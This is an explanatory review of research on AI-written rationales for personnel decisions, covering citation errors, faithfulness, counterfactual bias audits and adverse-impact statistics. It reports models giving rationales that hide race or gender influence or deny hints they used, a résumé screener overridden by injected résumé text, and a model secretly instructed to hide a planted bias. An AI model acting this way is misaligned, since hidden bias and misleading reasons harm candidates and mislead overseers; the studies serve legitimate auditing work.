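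Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied where errors enter three open-source research systems, each made up of several components that pass text to one another. They compared samples of each component's sentences with the material it had received. They counted missing or incomplete citations as errors, as well as invented content.

Components that summarised or extracted text from one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9–14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all the documents found by a search made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. Components that assembled the final reports made mistakes in 16.8–92.5% of sentences, with the highest rate in a system that ran on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, the component that assembled the final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them, and about 31% of those errors were inventions.

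Hirsch and colleagues slightly improved AI-Q's citations by telling its final component to avoid uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead of rewritten notes. Citation recall rose by 5%, and precision by 3 to 7 percentage points. An employer might similarly give A's original appraisals to the model, since a summary of earlier summaries is more likely to lose a qualifier or a source.

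A low error rate per claim can still leave many documents with errors. If 2% of claims were unsupported and the errors were independent, about 18% of rationales with ten claims would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Errors may instead cluster in a few answers, which would lower that share. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) therefore measures error rates for both single claims and whole answers, using 317 expert-validated questions on data protection and civil law.

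The audit *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) examines whether a résumé screener's decisions and reasons match the résumé, including when a company user or text in the résumé instructs the model to override its assessment. In one example, the model changed a candidate's status to "not met" while the evidence it reported still showed that the candidate had the required qualifications. In another, the decision stayed the same but the reasoning changed. These individual examples don't establish how often this happens, but they show that a checker can confirm that every quoted fact is in the résumé and still miss a conclusion that contradicts those facts.

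### Errors made by the checkers

Hirsch and colleagues also compared their automatic checker's labels with human labels on 50 sentences. Two graduate students labelled each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. The checker's label matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences. Because there were several labels to choose from, some of the mismatches may concern the type of mistake rather than whether there was one. The sample was also small.

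People also find grounding difficult to judge. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had people rate 240 model responses, including advice on maritime and military decisions. Grounding transparency, meaning how clearly a response conveyed its assumptions, sources or reasoning, averaged 2.43 out of 5, while plausibility and actionability scored well above the midpoint. But the raters agreed about grounding only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the low average is a rough indication that advice can seem usable without showing its basis.

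*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* reports that small specialised checkers such as MiniCheck match large language models at judging whether evidence supports a claim, for a fraction of the price. Cost therefore need not rule out routine checking. Deciding how to handle the checker's mistakes is harder.

Consider an invented set of 1,000 claims about employees, of which 50 are unsupported. A checker that catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones would produce these results:

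| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unsupported claims | 40 | 10 |
| 950 supported claims | 95 | 855 |

About 70% of the flags would be false alarms, and a manager who learned this might start to ignore them. If the system deleted every flagged claim automatically, employees would lose 95 supported statements about their work. Some employees might lose more than others, for instance those whose appraisals use unusual wording. An employer would need to test the checker on its own records and see whether the errors differ between groups of employees.

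### Causal claims that the records cannot support

A reason can be unsupported even when the facts it cites are documented. Suppose A's rationale includes the sentence "Sales rose by 20% after A took over the team, so A's leadership increased sales." The sales figures support the 20% and the personnel file supports the date, but neither shows that A's leadership caused the increase. Sales may have risen across the whole firm, or A may have inherited a large contract. A checker that finds both facts could still pass the whole sentence.

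Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models point out this kind of gap. Okumura wrote six business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. In one, a firm's staff spent an average of 40% less time writing reports after the firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflows at the same time.

Okumura gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, two versions of each scenario. In one, the user asked for an academic examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", and in the other, for advice to present at a management meeting. Each version was run ten times per model, for 480 responses. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation or described the comparison needed to establish a cause. A vague warning to "consider carefully" did not count.

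Between 91.7% and 100% of the academic responses were cautious, depending on the model, compared with 6.7–18.3% of the management advice. Nearly all of the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked, "How should we judge this?" In the other five, the user wanted help with a recommendation or an explanation for management, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. Okumura then asked the models, in one sentence, to reconsider their advice from the perspective of causal relationships, and 73.3–100% of the new responses were cautious.

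The academic prompt and the follow-up both mentioned causes, but the request for advice did not. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a business setting from the effect of asking about causation. It does show that managers who ask for a recommendation cannot rely on these models to point out the problem unprompted. Okumura suggests having one model make the proposal and another audit its causal claims, but the experiments did not test this.

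Every scenario called for caution, so the results also don't show whether the follow-up would make models doubt well-founded causal claims. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses. Okumura scored a sample of 50 blind and agreed with the model on 90% of them. All 50 were management advice that Claude Opus 4.7 had written.

### Judging a recommendation without a correct answer

Even if every claim about A is accurate, nobody can look up whether A or the runner-up will be the better team leader. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging such a recommendation by how well it holds up when the question changes. They call the range of situations over which a recommendation is supported its epistemic warrant, a term adapted from philosophy. Because nobody can observe warrant directly, they estimate it by running four tests in order:

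| Test | Example for A and the runner-up | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again | "Who would be the better team leader?", ten times | No warrant |
| Reword the question | Name the runner-up first, or ask who would be worse | No warrant |
| Make the situation more specific | Ask about leading a team of new recruits | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift the situation | Ask about management jobs in general | Basic warrant |

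The first test a recommendation fails determines its category, and a recommendation that passes all four tests has strong warrant. A conditional result can be useful to a manager. If the model recommends A in general but the runner-up for a team of new recruits, the manager needs to find out whether the new leader will have such a team.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 everyday and professional choices with seven models, using about 30 extra queries for each recommendation. The number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The models' stated confidence was unreliable. On one question about ticket sales, two models reported 100% confidence but changed their recommendation when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

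The questions had no correct answers, so Vardi and Sedoc validated the categories indirectly. People tended to agree with one another more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 for six of the seven models. The researchers also used 40 questions, some about hiring, for which experts had set or confirmed the expected category in advance. The test matched that category exactly for 30–60% of the questions, depending on the model. The test is therefore informative but too imprecise to settle an individual promotion.

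People's agreement with a model does not show that either is right, since they may share a prejudice. A model that always favoured the same kind of candidate could pass all four tests because its answers would be stable. Vardi and Sedoc also point out that a limited set of questions can make warrant look stronger than it is, because the test may miss a situation that would change the recommendation. They suggest letting decision-makers add their own variations, which would allow a manager who knows the team to test the recommendation against the team's actual circumstances.

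### Whether readers open the sources

Citations are meant to let the manager check a rationale, but most studies find that people rarely use them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) describes a small study in which 12 students were asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references for every system, yet they were mostly satisfied with the answers.

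Larger experiments give similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. Four of the answers came with links to sources. Participants clicked on at least one link in 22–28% of those tasks, depending on the type of answer, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any.

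Sun (2026) reports a much higher rate in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen. The thesis reprints *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 208 people reviewed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and they could open two evidence documents without leaving the page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation.

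Across the three groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, but they made people less likely to open every document (55–57% did, compared with 83% of those without an explanation). A promotion rationale is an explanation, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how managers would behave.

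Warren and colleagues suggest that people read more because the documents were part of the page, whereas earlier studies had used links to other websites. The task may also have encouraged reading, since participants had up to five minutes per claim and little to do except evaluate the verdict. A manager with forty promotions to approve has less time. Because every participant could open the documents, the experiment cannot show how much access to evidence improved their decisions.

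Some people also check far more than others. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted sources outside the AI system for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the system more used the evidence somewhat less. An employer that relies on managers to open citations may therefore get thorough checks from some and none from others. None of these experiments involved managers making personnel decisions.

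### Whether citations lend unearned authority

Citations could make a rationale more persuasive without making it more reliable if few readers open the sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer had no citations, one or five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions.

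Citations increased trust even when they were random, although relevant ones increased it more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. When they checked random ones, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with a representative sample of the US population, also found that links and citations increased trust even when they were incorrect or invented.

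In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers from an AI system. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, sources reduced agreement from 82.8% to 76.9% of participants. Without an explanation, they reduced it from 78.2% to 68.2%. Sources also increased agreement with correct answers, so people did not simply become more sceptical. But even among participants who clicked on a source, only 37% reached the correct answer when the system was wrong, compared with 24% of those who did not click.

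The sources in that experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas Ding and colleagues deliberately used random ones. This suggests that citations can help when they lead to evidence that might contradict the answer. An employer can make such citations more likely by checking each one before it reaches a manager, who probably won't check it.

The employer can also make checking easier. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested showing short quotations from the sources, because following links felt like too much work. In A's rationale, the rating of 4.2 could appear beside the line from the personnel file that contains it, with "no record found" beside the migration project. The manager would see that evidence was missing without clicking on anything. However, the "more committed" comment would also appear beside an accurate quotation, and the manager would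 have to know about the colleague's parental leave to see what was wrong with the comment.

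## Stated reasons and actual causes

Suppose the grounding check has removed the migration project from Employee A's rationale. The remaining claims, 30 months in post and an average rating of 4.2, are on file and meet the promotion rule. In this version of the case, the decision core is a language model that reads the personnel files and ranks the candidates. When someone at the firm replaces A's name with one more common in another ethnic group and changes nothing else, A drops from first place to third.

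Every sentence in the rationale is still true and supported, but the rationale does not mention that A's name helped produce the ranking, so it is grounded but not faithful. A checker can assess groundedness by comparing the rationale with the records. Faithfulness depends on whether the stated reasons are the factors that produced the output, and the personnel file contains no information about that.

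*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not influence it. A's rationale is incomplete, and it would also be unsound if A's rating had made no difference to the ranking. In the paper's example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and gives the woman a 74% chance of being better qualified. An explanation that cited only her skills would be incomplete if age or sex had affected that figure.

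Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often justified answers driven by stereotypes without mentioning the stereotyped feature, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Checking an explanation against a known cause

When a separate program makes the decision, researchers can compare the explanation with the program's calculation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions by conventional prediction programs. One program predicted which employees of Saudi companies would leave, and the researchers treated a predicted departure as grounds for refusing a promotion. They used SHAP, a standard method, to calculate how far each factor had pushed a prediction up or down. They gave the language models the three most influential factors for each person and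 the direction of each factor's effect.

The models only had to put this information into words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly said whether a factor had helped or hurt the person 98.6% of the time, but the two smallest models did so only 71% and 76% of the time. In most of the errors, the model gave a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. For example, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. It also told some employees with outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers".

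An employee who acted on such an explanation might try to change something that had helped. Better models make these errors less often, and software can catch many of the rest by comparing each stated direction with the calculation. When a language model makes the decision itself, the employer has to test the explanation by changing the input and seeing whether the decision changes.

### How a counterfactual test works

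A counterfactual test changes one attribute while holding everything else fixed. To test a hiring model for gender bias, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Make matched pairs by writing two versions of each résumé that differ only in the name and pronouns.
2. Run each version several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.
3. Compare the acceptance rates of the two versions.
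4. Check whether chance could explain the difference, with a stricter threshold if the audit covers many attributes.
5. Where the decision changed, check whether the model's reasoning cites gender as a reason.

Here are invented results for 1,000 résumés, with one final decision for each version:

| | Accepted with a man's name | Rejected with a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with a woman's name | 360 | 70 |
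| Rejected with a woman's name | 40 | 530 |

The model accepted 43% of the résumés with a woman's name and 40% of those with a man's. It made the same decision for both résumés in 890 of the 1,000 pairs. In 70 pairs it accepted only the résumé with the woman's name, and in 40 only the one with the man's. That is a net difference of 30 résumés in 1,000, or three percentage points.

If gender had no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, puts the probability of a split at least as uneven as 70 to 40 at about 0.5%, well below the usual 5% threshold. But an auditor who tested 50 attributes with no real effect would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰, if the tests were independent). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.1%, so the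 gender result is no longer significant. The model may still be biased, since 1,000 résumés may be too few to detect a bias of this size.

A model can also react to small changes in wording, and repeated runs do not remove this source of noise. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that changing a patient's gender altered a model's answer to 14.9% of medical questions, while rephrasing a sentence altered 14.1%. They recommend comparing the effect of changing each attribute with the effect of rewordings that change a similar amount of text. When they applied this comparison to an earlier medical study, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of those involved gender.

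Their method can still detect real bias. When they changed the gender in professional biographies from male to female, two models leaned slightly more towards "nurse" and away from "professor". The shift rarely changed the final answer, so counting only changed answers would have made the models look almost unbiased. A consistent direction of shift is therefore better evidence of bias than the number of changed answers alone.

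A model's output can mention something without stating that the model relied on it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives the example "Norway (which you mentioned)", which acknowledges a user's suggestion but does not show whether the suggestion determined the answer. An attribute that changes decisions but never appears among the stated reasons is an unverbalised bias.

### Bias that returns with realistic details

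*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used matched résumés to test whether instructions could prevent bias in hiring. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In simple prompts, the warnings kept differences in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, text from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the warnings, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

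The effect of asking for reasons was hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's company details, three leading models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to give brief reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model never mentioned either in its reasoning. One résumé described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model called the skills "transferable" and recommended an interview. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it cited a "lack of modern tech company experience" and rejected him. A single pair could differ by chance, but the model's interview rates in this test differed by 10 to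 11 percentage points overall.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms in a series of layers. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about two groups, such as men and women. The difference between the averages gave a direction, *u*, associated with gender, and they found the midpoint, *b*, between the groups along it. They then moved every activation, *v*, to that midpoint:

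edited activation = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

They did the same for race, at every layer and for every piece of text. The edit removes the difference between the groups along these directions and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged.

The edit worked much better than instructions. In four models with publicly available weights, it usually reduced the differences to less than one point and always to less than 2.5 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But in the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. However, closing even a 12-point gap by raising the disadvantaged half of the candidates would lift the average by only six points, so the edit probably affected more than the bias.

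An employer can use this method only if it can change the model's internal numbers. A manager who uses ChatGPT or Copilot cannot change them and depends on the developer to apply the method.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test for race and gender bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built software that also looks for biases nobody has thought to test. It groups the input files by similarity and shows 30 of them to a language model, which proposes attributes that might affect a decision. A second model writes matched pairs for each attribute, and a third discards attributes whose pairs differ in other ways. In the hiring test, the software removed these attributes and the duplicates, leaving 90 of the 260 proposed.

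The software tests the remaining attributes on larger and larger samples. It stops early when the evidence is strong or a significant result is unlikely. Stopping early cut the total cost by about a third. The software also drops an attribute if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Dismissing an attribute as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but repeating it from the résumé does not.

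Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés for a technology job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows the unverbalised hiring biases in percentage points. A range means that the software found the bias with several kinds of matched pair, such as pairs with different names and pairs with different pronouns.

| Model | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black candidates |
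|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured Black candidates. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job did not require Spanish.

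A dash can mean that a model showed no bias, but it can also mean that the model cited the attribute openly, so the bias did not count as unverbalised. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. An employer auditing for discrimination would also need to count biases that the model states openly.

These effects of about 3 to 5 points are smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Arcuschin and colleagues quote from Karvonen and Marks. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias, but in Karvonen and Marks's study it no longer did so once the prompt included a demand for selectivity. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) also reports that reasoning resolves some biases but creates more. Arcuschin and colleagues used different prompts and tests from Karvonen and Marks, so reasoning may explain only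 part of the gap.

Arcuschin and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because strict statistical tests miss small effects. But the effects that pass these tests also tend to be overestimated, because an effect is more likely to pass when chance has made it look larger. The researchers later wrote new pairs for nine attributes and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. Attributes that had counted as biases in earlier runs now had effects of 0.2 to 2.6 points, while the others had effects of 0.9 to 3.1 points. The direction of the effects never changed, so the study is better evidence of which groups the models favoured than of how much they favoured them.

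To test the software, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain loan applicants and hide the bias. The software detected 34 of 40 such biases. The study cost about $5,000 in model fees, or $97 for each bias it found. By their estimates, a similar audit of one model on 1,000 files would cost a few hundred dollars, which many employers could afford. The audit could still miss a bias that the proposing model did not suggest.

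### How much stated reasons reveal

Unfaithful explanations can still contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make judgements, such as whether an employee would soon leave, and to explain them. Other models then predicted how each model would judge a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure was the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed:

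(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations removed 11–37% of the predictors' errors. For comparison, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% would remove 30%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer. However, 5–15% of explanations misled every predictor. On one task, predicting people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely.

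This is consistent with the hiring studies. A bias that changes three decisions in 100 matters a great deal to those three candidates, even though it has little effect on how well an explanation predicts a model's behaviour overall.

An employer can also test a stated reason by experiment. If the reason is that the runner-up has never led a team, the firm can add that experience to a copy of the runner-up's file and rerun the ranking. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small models and questions about films and people. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific objections were about a supposedly missing fact that was in the text. In the main experiments, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did in one group of tests. In two other groups, the difference was not clear. A specific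 objection may therefore have had little to do with the decision.

### Whether a rationale can show fair treatment

If a colleague accuses the firm of ethnic bias, the firm might respond with A's rationale, which cites only time in post and ratings. But that rationale describes only what happened, and fair treatment depends partly on what would have happened if the candidates had had different names.

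Its silence about ethnicity is also weak evidence. A piece of evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

odds of fairness after reading = odds before × (chance of silence if fair ÷ chance of silence if biased)

If models almost never mention ethnicity, whether or not it affected the decision, a rationale that omits it barely changes the odds that the decision was biased. In Karvonen and Marks's study, for example, the model's reasoning did not mention ethnicity for any of the 63 résumés. A rationale that cites ethnicity as a reason would be useful evidence of unfair treatment, so reading rationales can expose some bias, though it cannot rule bias out.

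A model's explicit denial that a factor influenced its decision adds little evidence that it didn't. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told some law school applicants that "your gender and race played no role in this decision". That was correct, but the model's only basis for saying it was that the researchers had said so in the prompt. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models denied seeing hints that had influenced their answers.

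It is reasonable to think that people also reconstruct their reasons after deciding. That is a reason to doubt managers' explanations too, though some use it to argue that holding models to a higher standard is unfair. Researchers who study human discrimination also rely on matched pairs. As Arcuschin and colleagues note, an experiment published in 2004 found a 50% gap in callbacks between résumés with Black and white names. Models are easier to test this way because an employer can submit the same file a thousand times under different names, whereas a manager would soon notice the repetition.

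A stronger reply is that a justification can be valid whatever caused the decision. A mathematical proof is correct even if its author guessed the result first. Similarly, A is eligible for promotion regardless of why the model ranked A first. If the rule determined the whole decision, for instance by promoting everyone who qualified, a grounded rationale would be enough to show that the firm had applied the rule correctly.

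But the rule does not rank A against the other eligible employees. A's file contained the same facts when A came first and when A came third, and a model could probably write a reasonable justification for either result. Tamika Williams and Todd Baker received opposite decisions on the same résumé, each with plausible reasons. A good justification shows only that a fair process could have reached the decision.

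*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning every hint that influenced it. A short rationale has to leave things out, and the reasons it gives may be real. But if ethnicity influenced the decision and the rationale omits it, someone checking for discrimination lacks the information they need.

### What a name swap misses

An auditor can change an attribute and compare the model's decisions to see whether it affects them, in which direction and roughly how much, even when the model's reasoning never mentions it. But the test covers only the attributes the auditor changes, and a model can infer ethnicity or sex from other details.

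If a firm deleted all names before the model read the files, a name swap would find no difference. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige or in other ways, but the internal edit for race and gender greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

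Such a cue can be hard to separate from a real qualification. To investigate the preference for Spanish speakers, Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to résumés. In a first round with four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. That pattern suggests the models were responding to ethnicity as well as language skills, but none of the results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

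Personnel files contain many such cues. A's file might mention maternity leave or a leadership role in a women's network. If an auditor changed only the name and pronouns, the new file would describe a man who had taken maternity leave, and the model might still treat it as a woman's. Removing those details would make the pair more consistent, but it could also delete a role that deserves credit.

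A name swap also cannot reveal bias in the supervisors' ratings, because A's rating is 4.2 in both versions.

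## Bias amplification and how it is audited

An employer has to compare results across many employees to find out whether supervisors rate people like Employee A too generously. If it also knows how large a disparity was before it started using a system, it can tell whether the disparity has grown.

### Reproduction, transfer and amplification

The selection gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. Amplification is the growth in the size of that gap:

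selection gap = selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2

amplification = size of the gap with the system − size of the gap without it

In the earlier promotion example, the gap between men and women grew from 2 percentage points to 5, so the amplification was 3 points. A result of zero means the system reproduced the existing gap, and a negative result means it reduced the gap.

Bias transfer happens when people's own decisions take on the bias of the recommendations they see. The gap in outcomes between groups grows if an unbiased manager starts to follow a biased system, but it may shrink if a heavily biased manager follows a mildly biased system.

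The formula can miss a change in which group is favoured. If women trail men by 2 points before the system is introduced and lead by 2 points afterwards, the amplification is zero, although men are now at a disadvantage. An auditor should therefore report both gaps and which group each one favours.

The answer also depends on whether "without the system" means people's unaided decisions, the records the system learned from, or an earlier version of the model. Comparing last year with this year can mislead too, because the candidates may have changed. An employer would learn more by using the system for a random half of its decisions and comparing the two halves.

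### The adverse impact ratio

Auditors in the United States usually calculate a ratio instead of a gap:

adverse impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If an employer selects 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. That is below the 0.8 threshold in a federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule.

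A low ratio can arise by chance when the numbers are small. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a disparity as adverse impact only if it also passes a significance test:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. The disparity counts only if the result is at least 1.96 in absolute value. In the example it is 1.63, so the ratio of 0.67 does not count. With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, the result would be 2.31 and the disparity would count. A firm with a dozen people eligible for promotion will rarely have enough data for this test, even if its decisions are very unequal.

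The ratio can also make a large difference look small when most people pass. If an employer accepts 96% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the threshold. But the second group's rejection rate is five times the first group's.

The ratio also does not account for qualifications. A low ratio may have a legitimate explanation, and a ratio of 1.0 can hide a penalty against a better-qualified group. Bommasani and colleagues note that under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but does not necessarily make an employer's conduct illegal. They add that a 2025 executive order put this approach to discrimination under scrutiny, and that the consequences for enforcement are unclear.

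Finally, a ratio describes one set of decisions, so it can show amplification only if the employer also has an earlier ratio to compare it with. Even then, the ratio and the gap can support opposite conclusions. If two groups' selection rates rise from 3% and 2% to 30% and 27%, the gap triples from 1 to 3 percentage points, but the ratio improves from 0.67 to 0.90.

### How pooled results hide disparities

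Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using online games. Its software, which used machine learning but no language model, scored how each applicant played and recommended those who scored above 0.5. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, was 0.90, so the pooled figures showed no adverse impact.

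The results differed for individual positions. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had an adverse impact on them, and these positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. The researchers corrected for the large number of tests. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown an adverse impact on Black applicants.

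Pooling results across jobs can hide such disparities because they can cancel out. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants from each of two groups. For one job, the employer selects 80 from the first group and 40 from the second, and for the other it does the reverse. Each job has a selection-rate ratio of 0.5, but both groups have a pooled selection rate of 60%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary of their study, describes the tools as increasing racial bias. The study found disparities, but it had no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics, so it cannot show whether the software amplified or reduced bias. It also covers only the roughly 40% of applicants who reported their race, and the researchers do not know whom the employers eventually hired.

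### Bias from past records and shared tools

Bias can come from the model, old records, the wording of a rationale, or many employers' reliance on the same tool. The pymetrics data are relevant to old records and shared tools.

For each position, pymetrics trained its software to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. If an employer's staff mostly came from one group, the software could have learned to look for people who played like that group. The company tried to remove such bias from every model, but disparities remained. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, so they could not tell how much of the disparity came from the choice of employees. Even so, the disparities suggest that employers may not avoid bias by using a conventional decision core instead of a language model.

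Shared tools create a different problem, which the researchers call systemic rejection, where the same person is rejected for every position they apply to. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%. The researchers also used each position's actual rejection rate and confirmed that systemic rejection was more common than chance would predict. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all of them.

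They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, which probably did not share one screening vendor. But the two datasets differ in other ways, including job type. The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were, so some of those rejected everywhere may have been poorly suited to every job they applied for.

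The company pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people do not apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited the simulation to positions that similar applicants had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every position below 0.1%. It would have taken ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

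*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues against the idea that shared algorithms shut people out. If each firm hires the top-ranked candidate still available, rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all, because the pool keeps changing. With 100 candidates and 90 firms that each hire one person, ten people go without a job however many algorithms the firms use. This objection is weaker for a tool like pymetrics, which applied a fixed cutoff. An applicant who scored 0.4 failed regardless of who else had been hired.

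A large firm could produce the same pattern internally by using one model to rank candidates for every vacancy. An employee the model underrated would then lose out in every department.

### Bias from the model's training

In an early audit of language models, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can find résumés matching a job description. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models favoured female-associated names in 11.1% of cases. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit also found a preference for profiles associated with white candidates over those associated with Black candidates.

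More recent audits of instruction-following models often find the opposite. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. The profiles stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status, so the researchers could compare candidates with the same qualifications. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

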